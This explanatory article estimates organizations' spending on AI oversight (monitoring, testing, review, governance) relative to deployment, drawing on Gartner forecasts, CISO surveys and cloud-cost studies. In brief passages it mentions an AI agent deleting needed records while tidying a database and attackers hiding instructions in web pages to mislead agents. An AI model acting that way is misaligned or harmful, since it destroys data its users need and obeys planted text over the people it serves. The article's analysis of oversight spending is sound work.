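# How much organizations spend on overseeing AI compared with deploying it

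## What counts as oversight and what it is compared with

Oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of checking what AI systems do and correcting them when they go wrong. Organizations pay for it in addition to building and running the systems. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models. Deployers, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a software company whose programmers use a coding assistant, use models in their own work or products and usually buy them from a developer. Both spend money on oversight, as do governments, universities and charities that test or study models they do not own.

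No standard set of accounts shows how much of an organization's AI spending goes to oversight. Analysts have to piece the figure together from security budgets, cloud bills, staff counts and surveys, most of which were produced for other purposes. The result varies widely with the definitions used. A company can truthfully report 1% or 20%, depending on what it counts, and an analyst can get a figure far below 1% by comparing oversight spending with a large enough total.

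### The parts of oversight spending

Oversight spending means the money, staff time and computing power that go to monitoring, testing, reviewing or correcting AI systems, whoever pays. Monitoring means using software or people to watch a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions while it runs. The software is often a second AI model that reads what the first one produces. Testing before release looks for dangerous or faulty behavior. Human review includes a lawyer checking the citations in an AI-drafted brief, or a programmer reading AI-written code before it goes live.

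Governance staff decide which uses to allow, keep a list of the systems in use and deal with regulators. Incident response means investigating and repairing failures. Safety research develops the methods that the other kinds of oversight rely on, and developers do much of it themselves.

Organizations record these costs in different budgets. A monitoring tool is counted as software, a reviewer's time as ordinary payroll, and safety research as part of a research budget that also covers product improvements. When a source does define a "governance" category, it rarely matches the definition above. Flexera's *Why AI spending is the fastest-growing part of IT budgets* (2026), an article from a company that sells software for managing technology costs, comes close by putting model validation, security testing and policy enforcement in one budget layer, but that layer also includes licensing.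 Gartner's *The New AI Challenge Isn’t Adoption. It’s AI Spend* (2026) groups governance with data management and talent development. Gartner is a market research firm whose forecasts supply most of the worldwide totals in this field. Its grouping makes sense for advising managers but doesn't measure oversight, because cleaning a database or training an analyst does not check any AI system.

### The oversight share

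Let O stand for oversight spending, D for deployment spending and R for the cost of development. Deployment covers running AI systems and putting them to work: subscriptions, integration with existing software, and the computing power for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Development covers creating the models, including the computing power for training. The oversight share is then

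O / (O + D + R)

or oversight as a fraction of all AI spending, with oversight itself in the total. A share always belongs to somebody. One developer, all US companies and the whole world will each have a different one.

A simpler measure is O/D, the cents spent on oversight for each dollar spent on deployment. For a firm that trains no models, R is zero and each measure can be calculated from the other. If O/D equals r, the share equals r/(1 + r), so 25 cents of oversight per dollar of deployment gives a share of 20%. When O/D is only a few percent, the difference between the two measures is too small to matter.

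The choice between O/D and oversight share matters a lot for developers. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on oversight, $9 billion on running its models and $10 billion on creating new ones. Its oversight spending is 11% of its deployment spending (O/D) and 5% of its total spending (the oversight share). If it then doubles its development budget, O/D stays at 11% but the share falls to 3.3%, even though the company watches its running models as closely as before. O/D is therefore the better measure of whether checking keeps pace with use, while the share shows how an organization divides its whole effort. The share is also fairer to developers in one respect, because much of their oversight, such as testing before release, concerns models that have no deployment spending yet.

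The size of R matters. Gartner (2026) forecast that customers who rent AI computing from cloud companies would spend $23.3 billion on inference in 2026 and $19 billion on training. In that market, leaving training out of the denominator would raise any small oversight percentage by about 80%.

### Hard cases

Some spending has more than one purpose. The most contentious example is training that makes a model both safer and more useful. Developers train chat models on human judgments of good and bad answers. This teaches a model to follow instructions, which customers pay for, and also to refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, which is clearly correction of an AI system. Counting the whole cost as oversight would let a developer relabel much of its product budget as safety spending, while counting none of it would leave out spending on real corrections. The best rule is to count only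 what the developer spends beyond what usefulness alone would have required. If a $10 million round of training includes $2 million for examples of dangerous requests and for experts to grade the answers, $2 million is oversight and $8 million is development.

Outsiders seldom see accounts detailed enough to apply this rule. Even insiders must guess what they would have spent otherwise, because a model that abuses customers loses the company business as well as doing harm. An honest estimate is therefore a range, from a total that excludes all the doubtful spending to one that includes all of it.

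The time an employee spends checking AI-written code is clearly oversight, but programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI wrote any, so some of the cost would exist anyway. All the time spent checking AI output should still count toward the oversight share, because the share measures how much checking AI gets, whether or not the checking is new. The extra-cost rule makes sense for training because that spending serves two purposes at once, whereas review time serves only as checking. Someone who wants to know whether AI saves labor needs a different figure, the review time beyond what a colleague's code would have required. Checking also differs from simply using the system. A manager who reads an AI-written summary to learn what is in a document is using the system, but opening the document to see whether the summary is right is oversight.

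Whether content moderation counts as AI oversight depends on what the moderators inspect. A social network that pays people to remove abusive posts is overseeing its users. If it uses an AI classifier to find the posts, the classifier counts as deployment, and the staff who sample its decisions to see how often it errs are doing oversight. So are moderators who inspect the pictures made by a company's own image generator. Moderators who take down AI-generated fakes from elsewhere are a harder case. They look at AI output, but it is better to leave their cost out because they judge only the post and don't check or correct the system that made it.

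Oversight also excludes ordinary security for AI servers, such as the passwords, software patches and locked doors that protect them from intruders. A useful test is whether the organization would still need the control if the servers ran payroll instead. It would not need a log of every file that an AI agent opens (an agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code, with little human direction) or a sealed-off computing environment that keeps an agent away from the internet, so both count as oversight.

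AI that defends networks counts as deployment, not oversight of AI, just as AI that detects credit card fraud does. In the best-known table of AI spending, Gartner (2026) forecast in May that spending on "AI cybersecurity" would reach $51 billion in 2026, almost double the $26 billion of 2025 and about 2% of all AI spending. The forecast does not separate products that use AI to protect networks from products that protect or watch AI systems, so the 2% is neither an estimate of oversight's share nor an upper limit on it.

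Oversight spending is also easy to undercount, because vendors build oversight into products that count as deployment. In its July forecast for AI models and platforms, Gartner (2026) expected buyers to turn to platforms that help them choose tools, control costs, monitor performance and enforce policy. A company that pays one subscription for such a platform will record no oversight spending in its accounts, even though part of the subscription pays for oversight.

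### One firm with three answers

A hypothetical insurance company that trains no models spends $10 million a year on AI in total. It pays $100,000 for software that logs what its AI tools do and flags suspicious outputs, and $400,000 for a few employees who test new tools and run its AI policy. Another 200 employees, who handle claims, each spend two hours a week, fifty weeks a year, checking letters and decisions drafted by an AI system. Those 20,000 hours cost $1.5 million at $75 an hour. The other $8 million pays for subscriptions, computing, integration and staff training.

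| What the firm counts as oversight | Amount | Oversight share | O/D, with everything else as deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated monitoring tools | $0.1 million | 1% | 1.0% |
| Tools, governance and testing staff | $0.5 million | 5% | 5.3% |
| Tools, staff and employees' review time | $2.0 million | 20% | 25% |

Only the 20% figure fits the full definition, and it depends mostly on the time claims handlers spend checking, which is the cost the firm is least likely to record. The share drops to about 14% if they spend one hour a week on checking and rises to 30% if they spend four. Few companies know how many hours their own staff spend on this.

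Review time also tends to be missing from the denominator. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asked US executives what their firms spend on AI and told them to include software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and IT support. The list did not mention the time employees spend checking outputs. The insurance company would probably answer $8.5 million. Dividing its full $2 million of oversight by that answer gives 23.5%, which is not a meaningful share because the $2 million includes review time and the $8.5 million does not. Any cost counted in the numerator has to be counted in the denominator as well.

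A high oversight share does not necessarily mean good oversight, because the share rises if the AI system drafts worse letters and the claims handlers need twice as long to fix them.

### Worldwide, business and developer spending

The largest sum in common use is Gartner's forecast of worldwide AI spending. Gartner (2026) forecast $2.52 trillion for 2026 in January and raised that to $2.59 trillion in May. The May figure is the one most often quoted. In November, Gartner forecast about $4 trillion for 2027, 47.5% more than in 2026. The accompanying table, which appears in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives $2.746 trillion for 2026.

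Infrastructure makes up $1.563 trillion of that, or 57%, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Services such as consulting and integration come to $576 billion and software to $458 billion. The rest goes to everything else, including AI models. Gartner's infrastructure category covers AI servers, networking equipment, chips, devices and rented AI computing, and servers are the biggest item at $527.6 billion. Because the category includes both servers and rented computing, the total may count both a machine that a cloud company buys in 2026 and the rent that customers pay for it that year. The forecast is meant to measure sales across an industry, not any organization's budget.

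Business spending is far smaller, and the total depends on which costs are counted besides the models themselves. Gartner expects buyers worldwide to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, with $28 billion going to generative models and $36 billion to platforms for building applications and for data science. That figure excludes hardware, consulting and staff. Barrero and colleagues count more kinds of costs and get a much larger total for the United States alone. They found that private firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, and multiplied the 2026 figure by private nonfarm employment to reach about $280 billion.

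The researchers acknowledge that this estimate is rough. A few firms spend enormous amounts, so they capped the top 1% of answers; without the cap, the average would be $3,108 per employee and the total around $420 billion. More than half of the respondents expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, so the oversight share at a typical firm could be very different from the share of all the dollars that firms spend. Record-keeping is another weakness, as only 31% of organizations in Flexera's own survey said they could accurately see what they spend on AI software.

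Computing power is the natural starting point for developers because it is their most visible large cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This sum combines D and R, and it includes some O because safety research and monitoring use the same chips. It leaves out salaries, which make up a good part of oversight spending. The published categories also fit together poorly. Anthropic's annual rate nearly equals the $42 billion that Gartner forecast for the entire market in rented AI computing, so Gartner's category presumably misses much of what developers pay for.

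### Construction and running costs

Any plausible amount of oversight spending looks tiny next to Gartner's worldwide total of $2.746 trillion for AI. If businesses everywhere spent ten cents on oversight for every dollar they spent on AI models and platforms, oversight would come to $6.4 billion. That is 9% of the combined spending on models, platforms and oversight, but only 0.23% of Gartner's total, because that total also includes servers, chips, devices and consulting contracts, most of them bought by companies preparing for future demand. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, reported another Gartner forecast, that AI providers would spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

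Higher server prices can also shrink oversight's share of AI spending, because they raise worldwide AI spending even when the amount of oversight stays the same. In November, Gartner attributed part of the growth in server spending to "memflation", the rising cost of servers as memory chips become more expensive.

A deeper problem is that construction and running costs cover different periods. A data center is a capital purchase, which its owner pays for once and uses for years. Oversight is mostly a yearly cost, made up of salaries, subscriptions and computing time. Epoch AI estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion to build and equip, and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. If its owner also spent $100 million a year on oversight, that would be 0.26% of total spending in a year that included the whole construction bill, and 10% the following year, with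 construction finished.

Neither number describes the owner's priorities well. The usual remedy is to spread the cost of the purchase over its working life. *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the consulting firm BCG assumes AI chips last five years on average. (The $2.6 trillion is what BCG thinks the industry will need each year by 2030, and it is close to Gartner's May forecast for 2026 only by coincidence.) Over five years, $38 billion comes to $7.6 billion a year. With operating costs and oversight added, the total is $8.6 billion and the oversight share is 1.2%. This share is still somewhat too low, because the building and its power equipment will outlast the chips, though including interest on the construction loans would lower it.

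Fast growth makes the distortion worse. Gartner's infrastructure figures rise by roughly half each year. If purchases grow at that pace and equipment wears out evenly over five years, the cost of the equipment used up in a year is only about half of what buyers spend that year. The rest pays for later computing, and the cost of overseeing that computing will also appear in later budgets.

Most deployers avoid this problem because they rent their AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives at US companies for *AI, productivity, and work* and found that subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at firms with at least 500 employees. The typical firm treats its AI spending as a yearly expense, while technology companies upstream build the data centers. Those companies gradually recover the cost of their buildings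 and chips through their prices. A deployer's yearly AI bill therefore includes part of the construction cost, and yearly oversight spending can be divided by that bill without any adjustment.

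## Security and cloud budgets as a yardstick

Researchers survey companies every year about their cybersecurity spending, and the results offer an indirect way to estimate spending on AI oversight. The estimate uses the security ratio, which is cybersecurity spending divided by total information technology (IT) spending. If a firm spends a tenth of its IT budget on security, it may spend a similar share of its AI budget on oversight.

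The security ratio serves here as a yardstick for how much firms are willing to pay to control the risks of a technology they depend on. It does not measure oversight, since a firm could have a ratio of 10% and spend nothing on checking its AI. Applying the ratio to AI assumes that AI poses threats like those security teams already handle, that firms have similar reasons to spend money on them, and that AI oversight is about as mature as security, so that budgets have had time to settle.

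### The security ratio in surveys

IANS Research, which advises corporate security teams, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives, publish a yearly benchmark. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* put the average security ratio at 10.9%, down from 11.9% in 2024. The researchers surveyed 587 chief information security officers (CISOs) between April and August 2025. About 88% of them worked in the United States. Financial firms and technology firms each made up 21% of the sample, and retail and hospitality only 6%.

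The CISOs reported their own budgets, and IANS encourages them to use the results when asking for more money. This makes the figures mildly suspect, though a CISO gains little by exaggerating a budget that will be averaged anonymously with others. A bigger limitation is that the average gives a company with a $1 million security budget the same weight as one with a $30 million budget.

The ratio has probably fallen since then. The 2026 edition of the benchmark found that security budgets grew 5% on average, according to *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026). Gartner (2026) forecast in July that worldwide IT spending would grow 14.2% in 2026. If IT budgets at the surveyed companies grew that fast, their security ratio would now be about 10%. Their IT budgets probably grew more slowly, because much of the worldwide growth comes from building data centers,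 so the current ratio is likely between 10% and 10.9%.

Industries differ a great deal. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) reported an average of 5.8% among 201 CISOs surveyed in December 2025. RH-ISAC is an association through which retailers and hospitality companies share security information, and IANS helped produce this survey too. Shops and hotels may have less to lose from an intrusion than banks do, but part of the gap comes from the survey's method. Respondents picked a range, such as 6–7%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, leaving out the 19% of respondents who chose "more than 10%" because that range has no midpoint. If those companies spent 15% on average, the overall figure would be about 7.5%.

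The same survey shows how imprecise such numbers can be. On average, respondents put security spending at 0.75% of revenue and IT spending at 3.9%. Those averages make security spending equal to 19% of IT spending, more than three times the 5.8% that respondents gave when asked directly. RH-ISAC attributes the discrepancy to the use of ranges and to respondents who estimated instead of calculating, and it advises readers not to treat the figures as exact.

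Results also depend on who runs the survey. Cloudflare, which sells security services, reported that 53% of organizations in its survey spent between 11% and 20% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity and another 28% spent at least 20%, so at least four-fifths were above the IANS average. A security vendor benefits when buyers believe their competitors spend heavily, and its survey may also reach companies already strongly interested in security. The IANS figure is better to use because IANS describes its sample and doesn't sell security products.

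### The security ratio in market totals

The other way to calculate the ratio is to divide the world's security spending by its IT spending. Gartner expects organizations to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. Its July forecast for all IT spending was $6.37 trillion. The ratio is 3.9%, little more than a third of the survey result.

Most of the difference comes from the IT total, which includes much that a CISO would not count as the company's IT budget. Gartner (2025) broke down an earlier forecast for 2026 and put communications services, such as phone contracts, at $1.36 trillion and devices at $836 billion. Households buy a large part of both. Subtracting these two categories from the July total leaves about $4.2 trillion and raises the ratio to 5.9%. Subtracting another $582 billion for data center systems, which technology companies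 buy in enormous quantities, raises it to about 7%. Together, these subtractions remove somewhat too much, since ordinary companies also buy laptops, phone service and servers.

Staff costs explain less of the remaining gap than one might expect. Gartner's security forecast covers software, services and network security but has no category for in-house employees, while staff and compensation make up 39% of the average budget in the IANS survey. Gartner's IT total leaves out in-house employees too. If staff also made up 39% of all IT spending, omitting them from both security and IT spending would leave the IANS ratio at 10.9%. If they made up only 25% of IT spending, the ratio would fall to 8.9%. Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) avoided this problem in *NIS Investments 2025*, a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, by asking organizations to include employees,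 contractors and outsourcing in both their IT and their security figures.

The remaining difference probably reflects the mix of companies. Gartner's totals are global and give more weight to big spenders, whereas the IANS average comes mostly from US firms in industries that attract attackers. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports average security budgets ranging from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to over $30 million at companies with more than $10 billion. A $1 million budget is 1% of $100 million in revenue, while a $30 million budget is only 0.3% of $10 billion. If IT spending as a share of revenue falls less steeply than this as companies grow, an average that counts companies equally will be higher than one weighted by spending.

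The ratio of about 10% is more suitable for predicting what a typical US company might spend on AI oversight. The 3.9% ratio is better for worldwide totals, provided that the AI total includes the same kind of hardware.

### What cloud bills add

A cloud bill is what a company pays for rented computing. Many companies also get their AI models through their cloud providers, so the cloud bill reflects AI use more closely than the IT budget does. Ideally, a published breakdown would show how much of the bill goes to AI, to security and to observability, meaning the logs, measurements and alerts that engineers use to monitor their software.

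The headline results of the main cloud surveys deal with other questions. The FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026) found that 98% of 1,192 respondents manage AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. The foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, supports people who manage technology costs, a practice known as FinOps. The result shows how common AI bills have become among organizations with such specialists, but not how large those bills are, because a company that spends 1% of its cloud budget on AI counts the same as one that spends 50%.

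Flexera's (2026) yearly study of cloud customers reported that 85% of organizations find it challenging to manage their cloud spending, and that 63% have a FinOps team. TechInformed's *AI workloads drive estimated cloud waste to 29%* adds that the 753 respondents, 62% in the United States, believed that 29% of their spending on rented infrastructure and platforms was wasted. Flexera sells cost-management software, so it has a commercial interest in a high number. Waste also affects any ratio based on cloud bills. A company that cut its bill by 29% and kept security spending the same would see security's share rise by about 40% without being any safer.

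Worldwide spending totals can provide a rough estimate of AI's share of the cloud bill. Gartner's May forecast of $2.6 trillion in AI spending equals 41% of its July forecast for IT spending, but the AI figure includes the data center boom. Without AI infrastructure, it falls to $1.16 trillion, or 18% of IT spending. The two forecasts may define their categories differently, and the AI figure includes consulting, which doesn't appear on a cloud bill. For a company that rents its AI, 20% is a reasonable starting estimate, though 10% and 40% are both plausible.

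The security share of a cloud bill is also smaller than the security ratio, because the bill contains no salaries. Software made up 29% of security budgets in the 2025 IANS survey. Multiplied by the security ratio of 10.9%, that is 3.2% of IT spending. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that software's share of security budgets had grown to 35% by 2026, which would bring the figure to a little under 4% of IT spending. Software invoices therefore leave out about two-thirds of what a company spends on security. The calculation that follows uses the full ratio because oversight spending includes staff time.

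The 10% for observability in the example is an assumption, not a survey result. Vendors' figures on observability need the same caution as Cloudflare's on security. Grafana Labs, for instance, sells observability tools and also surveys people who use such tools.

### From budget shares to an oversight estimate

Let *a* be the share of the bill that goes to AI, *s* the security ratio and *m* the share for observability. If the company secures and monitors AI as intensively as everything else, the predicted oversight spending, as a share of the whole bill, is

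a × (s + m)

The AI share multiplies observability spending as well as the security ratio, because most observability logs come from websites, databases and payroll systems that have nothing to do with AI.

By this yardstick, a company with a $10 million cloud bill, $2 million of it for AI, would spend $218,000 on protection against AI risks, using a security ratio of 10.9%. Observability would add $200,000 at 10%. The total of $418,000 is 4.2% of the whole bill and 20.9% of the AI part.

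| Change to the inputs | Predicted oversight spending | Share of the whole bill | Oversight share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 20%, s = 10.9%, m = 10%) | $0.42 million | 4.2% | 20.9% |
| AI share halved | $0.21 million | 2.1% | 20.9% |
| AI share doubled | $0.84 million | 8.4% | 20.9% |
| Security ratio halved | $0.31 million | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Security ratio doubled | $0.64 million | 6.4% | 31.8% |
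| Observability halved | $0.32 million | 3.2% | 15.9% |
| Observability doubled | $0.62 million | 6.2% | 30.9% |
| All three halved | $0.10 million | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| All three doubled | $1.67 million | 16.7% | 41.8% |

The AI share has no effect on the last column, because dividing a × (s + m) by *a* leaves s + m. A firm's AI bill therefore affects the predicted oversight spending in dollars but not the oversight share. That is fortunate, because AI's share of the bill is hard to estimate. The predicted dollar amount, however, varies sixteenfold between the last two rows.

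The 20.9% is almost certainly too high. Security teams search many of the same logs that engineers use to find faults, so adding the two shares counts some spending twice. Much of observability also isn't AI oversight, because a company would need it even for payroll servers. An alert that a server has run out of memory, for example, is not a check on what an AI system wrote. If only a quarter of the observability spending went to inspecting the AI's behavior, the prediction would drop to 13.4%. Excluding observability and using the ratio from Gartner's totals would reduce it to 3.9%. The yardstick therefore gives a range of about 4% to 21%, even if the analogy holds.

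### Whether the threats are similar

Security teams mostly guard against people who want to steal data, extort money or break things. Some AI risks fit this pattern. In the RH-ISAC survey, 74% of CISOs named data leakage through public AI tools as a key concern, and preventing leaks is ordinary security work. An outsider who hides instructions in a web page to mislead an AI agent is also a familiar kind of attacker.

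But AI systems also cause harm with no attacker involved. A chatbot can quote the wrong refund policy, and an agent told to tidy up a database can delete records the company needs. Access controls would not stop the agent, because it has a valid password and permission to make changes. The closest equivalent in security is monitoring for employees who misuse their access, but that monitoring looks for rare misconduct among people whose ordinary work a manager already supervises. With AI, the ordinary work itself needs checking, and there may be far more of it than any employee produces.

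AI risks add to existing security risks. A BCG survey of about 300 security leaders found that they must keep defending ordinary networks, applications and data while also securing AI systems and responding to attackers who use AI. A company that wanted equal protection from intruders and from its own AI's mistakes would need to spend more than its security ratio suggests.

The comparison leaves out much of what the insurance company in the earlier example spends on oversight. The company spends $8.5 million on AI, excluding the time its claims handlers spend checking. Applying the 10.9% yardstick to that figure gives about $930,000 for oversight, nearly twice the $500,000 the company actually spends on dedicated tools and staff. The claims handlers' checking costs another $1.5 million, and security budgets include little that corresponds to it. Employees spend time on suspicious emails and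 login codes, but CISOs don't count that time as security spending. The yardstick is therefore a reasonable guide only to spending on dedicated tools and staff. Even that estimate can be too high, though it may still fall far short of the total spent on oversight.

### Whether firms have similar reasons to spend

The surveys suggest that security budgets depend heavily on what companies can afford. Lagonsin reports that among CISOs whose budgets grew in 2026, 48% attributed the growth to increased business or operational risk and only 3% mainly to a major breach elsewhere in their industry. Retail and hospitality CISOs who expected an increase were more likely to credit company growth (37%) or a routine annual adjustment (34%) than regulation (16%) or an incident (7%). Muncaster reports that 71% of venture-backed companies raised their security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly listed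 companies.

If spending on AI oversight follows the same pattern, it will grow at companies that are doing well, whether or not they have the riskiest AI. Companies may also feel less pressure to spend on AI oversight than on security. A company whose customer records are stolen faces repairs, lawsuits and bad publicity, while a person wrongly denied a claim by an AI system may never find out why.

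IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), based on 355 CISOs at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, found that security's share of IT spending was falling because AI and other infrastructure took a disproportionate part of the new money. The full 2025 survey allows a rough estimate of how much of the new money went to security. Suppose a company spent $11.9 million of a $100 million IT budget on security in 2024 and matched the survey averages in 2025. Its security spending would have grown 4% to $12.4 million, which would be 10.9% of an IT budget of about $113.5 million. Security would therefore have received about $0.5 million of the $13.5 million in new IT spending, or 3.5 cents per dollar.

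This figure is uncertain because different companies answered in the two years. Gartner's totals show no such decline. Gartner (2025) forecast $213 billion of security spending for 2025, or 3.8% of that year's IT total, compared with 3.9% for 2026. Still, the surveys are closer to what individual companies do, and they suggest that an extra dollar for AI brings much less security spending than the average IT dollar has. Much of the new security money also buys AI to defend networks, which is not oversight of AI. Lagonsin reports that "AI for security" is the main priority for new spending at 69% of CISOs.

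### Whether AI oversight is as mature

The maturity assumption is the weakest part of the analogy. IANS observes that many organizations, especially in heavily regulated industries, have already bought the basics of a security program, such as login controls and laptop protection software, and now spend mainly on running and improving them. The security ratio had also climbed from 8.6% in 2020 before reaching its recent level.

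Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports that 65% of large organizations have a head of AI security but that accountability for AI governance remains unsettled. AI policies have spread faster than AI security budgets. Only 3% of the organizations in the RH-ISAC survey had no AI policy, and 70% of the CISOs had AI among their responsibilities. Nearly 90% expected to spend more on AI security, but largely by moving money from elsewhere in their existing budgets.

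In the 2026 IANS survey, according to Lagonsin, about 70% of organizations that track AI as its own budget item or subcategory reported increased AI funding, compared with 42% of those that include it in the general security budget and 31% of those that pay for it from IT, data or innovation budgets. A separate budget item may protect the money from competing demands, but it is just as likely that companies create one because they have already decided to spend more.

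Current spending on AI oversight could be much lower than the yardstick predicts because the field is immature, even if the two eventually converge. Gartner expects buyers to spend $1.16 trillion on AI other than infrastructure, and 10.9% of that would be $127 billion for oversight. If software made up 35% of oversight spending, as it does in security, buyers would spend about $44 billion on oversight software, but Gartner (2026) forecast only $2.8 billion for products that secure or govern AI. Staff time and AI platforms with built-in monitoring may account for some of the difference, but spending on them would have to be very large to account for all of it.

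## What deployers spend on governing and checking AI

Sales of software for governing and securing AI are the most direct published evidence of what deployers spend on oversight. Gartner forecasts that these sales will reach $2.8 billion in 2026, 83% more than in 2025. The market, which Gartner calls "securing AI", includes software that helps organizations use AI safely, responsibly and in line with regulations.

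### Products that govern and secure AI

| Segment | What the products do | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protect a firm's AI applications from attacks such as hidden instructions | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | Limit which AI tools employees use and what data they enter | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | List a firm's AI systems, enforce its policies and collect evidence for auditors | $275 million | $462 million |
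| AI gateways | Carry requests between a firm's software and AI models, so that the firm can log or block them | $251 million | $429 million |
| Other | Not defined | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |
| Total | | $2,835 million | $4,783 million |

Most of the products in the four named segments count as oversight, because a firm would not need them for servers running conventional software such as payroll. But nearly half the money falls under "other", and some of that may pay for ordinary security.

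Gartner's figures for AI governance spending conflict. In February, *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put the total at $492 million in 2026, but the August forecast is only $275 million for governance platforms. Gartner may have lowered its estimate, or the February figure may include products that the August table lists under other categories. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the $64 billion that Gartner expects buyers to spend on AI models and platforms.

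The whole securing-AI market would be 4.2% of combined spending on models, platforms and these products, but only 0.24% of the $1.16 trillion that Gartner forecast in May for all AI spending other than infrastructure. Gartner's growth rates imply that the latter share is rising slowly, from about 0.20% in 2025 to about 0.30% in 2027, because sales of these products are growing faster than other non-infrastructure AI spending.

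Both percentages understate spending on oversight because they leave out staff time and built-in monitoring. Gartner predicts that large vendors of governance platforms and gateways will probably keep their lead by adding AI features to systems many customers already own, so built-in monitoring may become more common.

### The 17-to-1 claim

An August 2026 post on Software Strategies Blog, *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth*, distinguishes securing AI from "AI-amplified security", Gartner's term for security products with AI built in, such as firewalls and laptop protection. In March the same blog claimed that enterprises spend 17 times more on AI-powered security tools than on securing AI itself, with 2025 totals of $49 billion and $2.8 billion. It cited a Gartner forecast that only subscribers can read.

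The ratio of $49 billion to $2.8 billion is correctly given as 17.5, but the year is wrong. Gartner's summary table from the same forecast puts all AI cybersecurity at $25.9 billion in 2025 and $51.3 billion in 2026, and only the 2026 total is large enough to include $49 billion. The blog's August post also dates the AI-amplified figure, now $48.5 billion, to 2026, and adding $2.8 billion gives exactly $51.3 billion. For 2025, Gartner's figures imply about $24.4 billion and $1.5 billion, a ratio of 16. The blog reports forecasts for 2030 of $204.5 billion and $16.4 billion, which would lower the ratio to 12.

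The corrected ratio is still a poor measure of how much firms neglect oversight. AI-amplified security is part of existing security budgets. When a vendor adds an AI feature to its firewall, a customer who renews the contract counts as buying AI-amplified security, perhaps without noticing the feature. The comparison also leaves out the chatbots, coding assistants and other AI that firms use outside their security departments, which is most of what they need to oversee.

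Longer-term forecasts for this market are too inconsistent to be of much use. Software Strategies Blog cites a Gartner prediction that "guardian agents", AI systems that monitor and govern other AI agents, will take 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. That share of the $753 billion market Gartner forecast for 2029 would be $75 billion to $113 billion, roughly five to seven times what Gartner expects buyers to spend on all products for securing AI in 2030.

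### Policies and monitoring in surveys

Estimates of how many organizations have an AI policy range from under half to nearly all. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 185 business transformation leaders by the conference organizer Business Transformation World Summit. Of their organizations, 46% had an AI governance policy, and 27% had neither a policy nor plans for one. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* found policies at 75% of organizations. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. In the RH-ISAC survey of retail and hospitality CISOs, that share was 3%.

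The choice of respondents probably explains much of this spread. A CISO may have written the AI policy, while a manager leading a reorganization may not know it exists. The questions also differ. A page of rules on using chatbots might count as an "AI policy" in one survey but not as a "governance policy" in another.

According to Bacudo, the share of organizations increasing their investment in AI-driven transformation rose 46%, while the adoption of governance policies rose 7%. Both figures are based on counts of organizations, not on dollars spent.

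Monitoring is a better indicator of spending, because its cost grows with the use of AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that AI systems need independent outside evaluation. It states in support that fewer than half of organizations monitor their AI systems in production, and only 9% of small firms do.

In an online survey that Gradient Flow ran between February and May 2025, 48% of respondents said their organizations monitored production systems for accuracy, misuse and drift (a gradual change in how well a system performs). That figure is based on 316 of the 351 people surveyed, because the analysis excluded organizations with no active interest in generative AI. Pacific AI, an AI governance company, sponsored the survey, and both companies recruited participants through their newsletters.

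The 9% figure for small firms is doubtful because Gradient Flow lists it among the survey's key findings but gives 29% in the closing section. Organizations with 500 or fewer employees supplied about 112 of the original participants, so the two percentages represent at most 10 and 32 people. The 29% fits better with the survey's other results for small firms. Of these firms, 36% had someone in charge of AI governance, compared with 62–64% of larger firms, and 36% had a plan for responding to AI incidents, compared with 51–62% of larger firms.

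Some organizations that didn't report monitoring may have had no AI in production to monitor. Only 30% of those surveyed had put generative AI into production, and just 4% of small firms had several such systems running. Since 48% reported monitoring, many respondents must have had older kinds of AI in mind or counted tests and pilots. The survey therefore can't show what fraction of running systems are unmonitored. It is also more than a year old, and AI use has grown greatly since.

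Monitoring may be rarer in some fields and countries. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a post-deployment surveillance plan, though this reflects suppliers' planning more than hospitals' spending. ServiceNow, which sells AI governance software, found that 22% of enterprises in India have testing, auditing and risk-assessment processes, according to *India's enterprise AI investment surges 119 pc but governance lags* (2026), by the news agency IANS (unrelated to IANS Research). ServiceNow also found that AI takes up 16.6% of the average Indian IT budget, close to the 20% assumed in the cloud-bill example.

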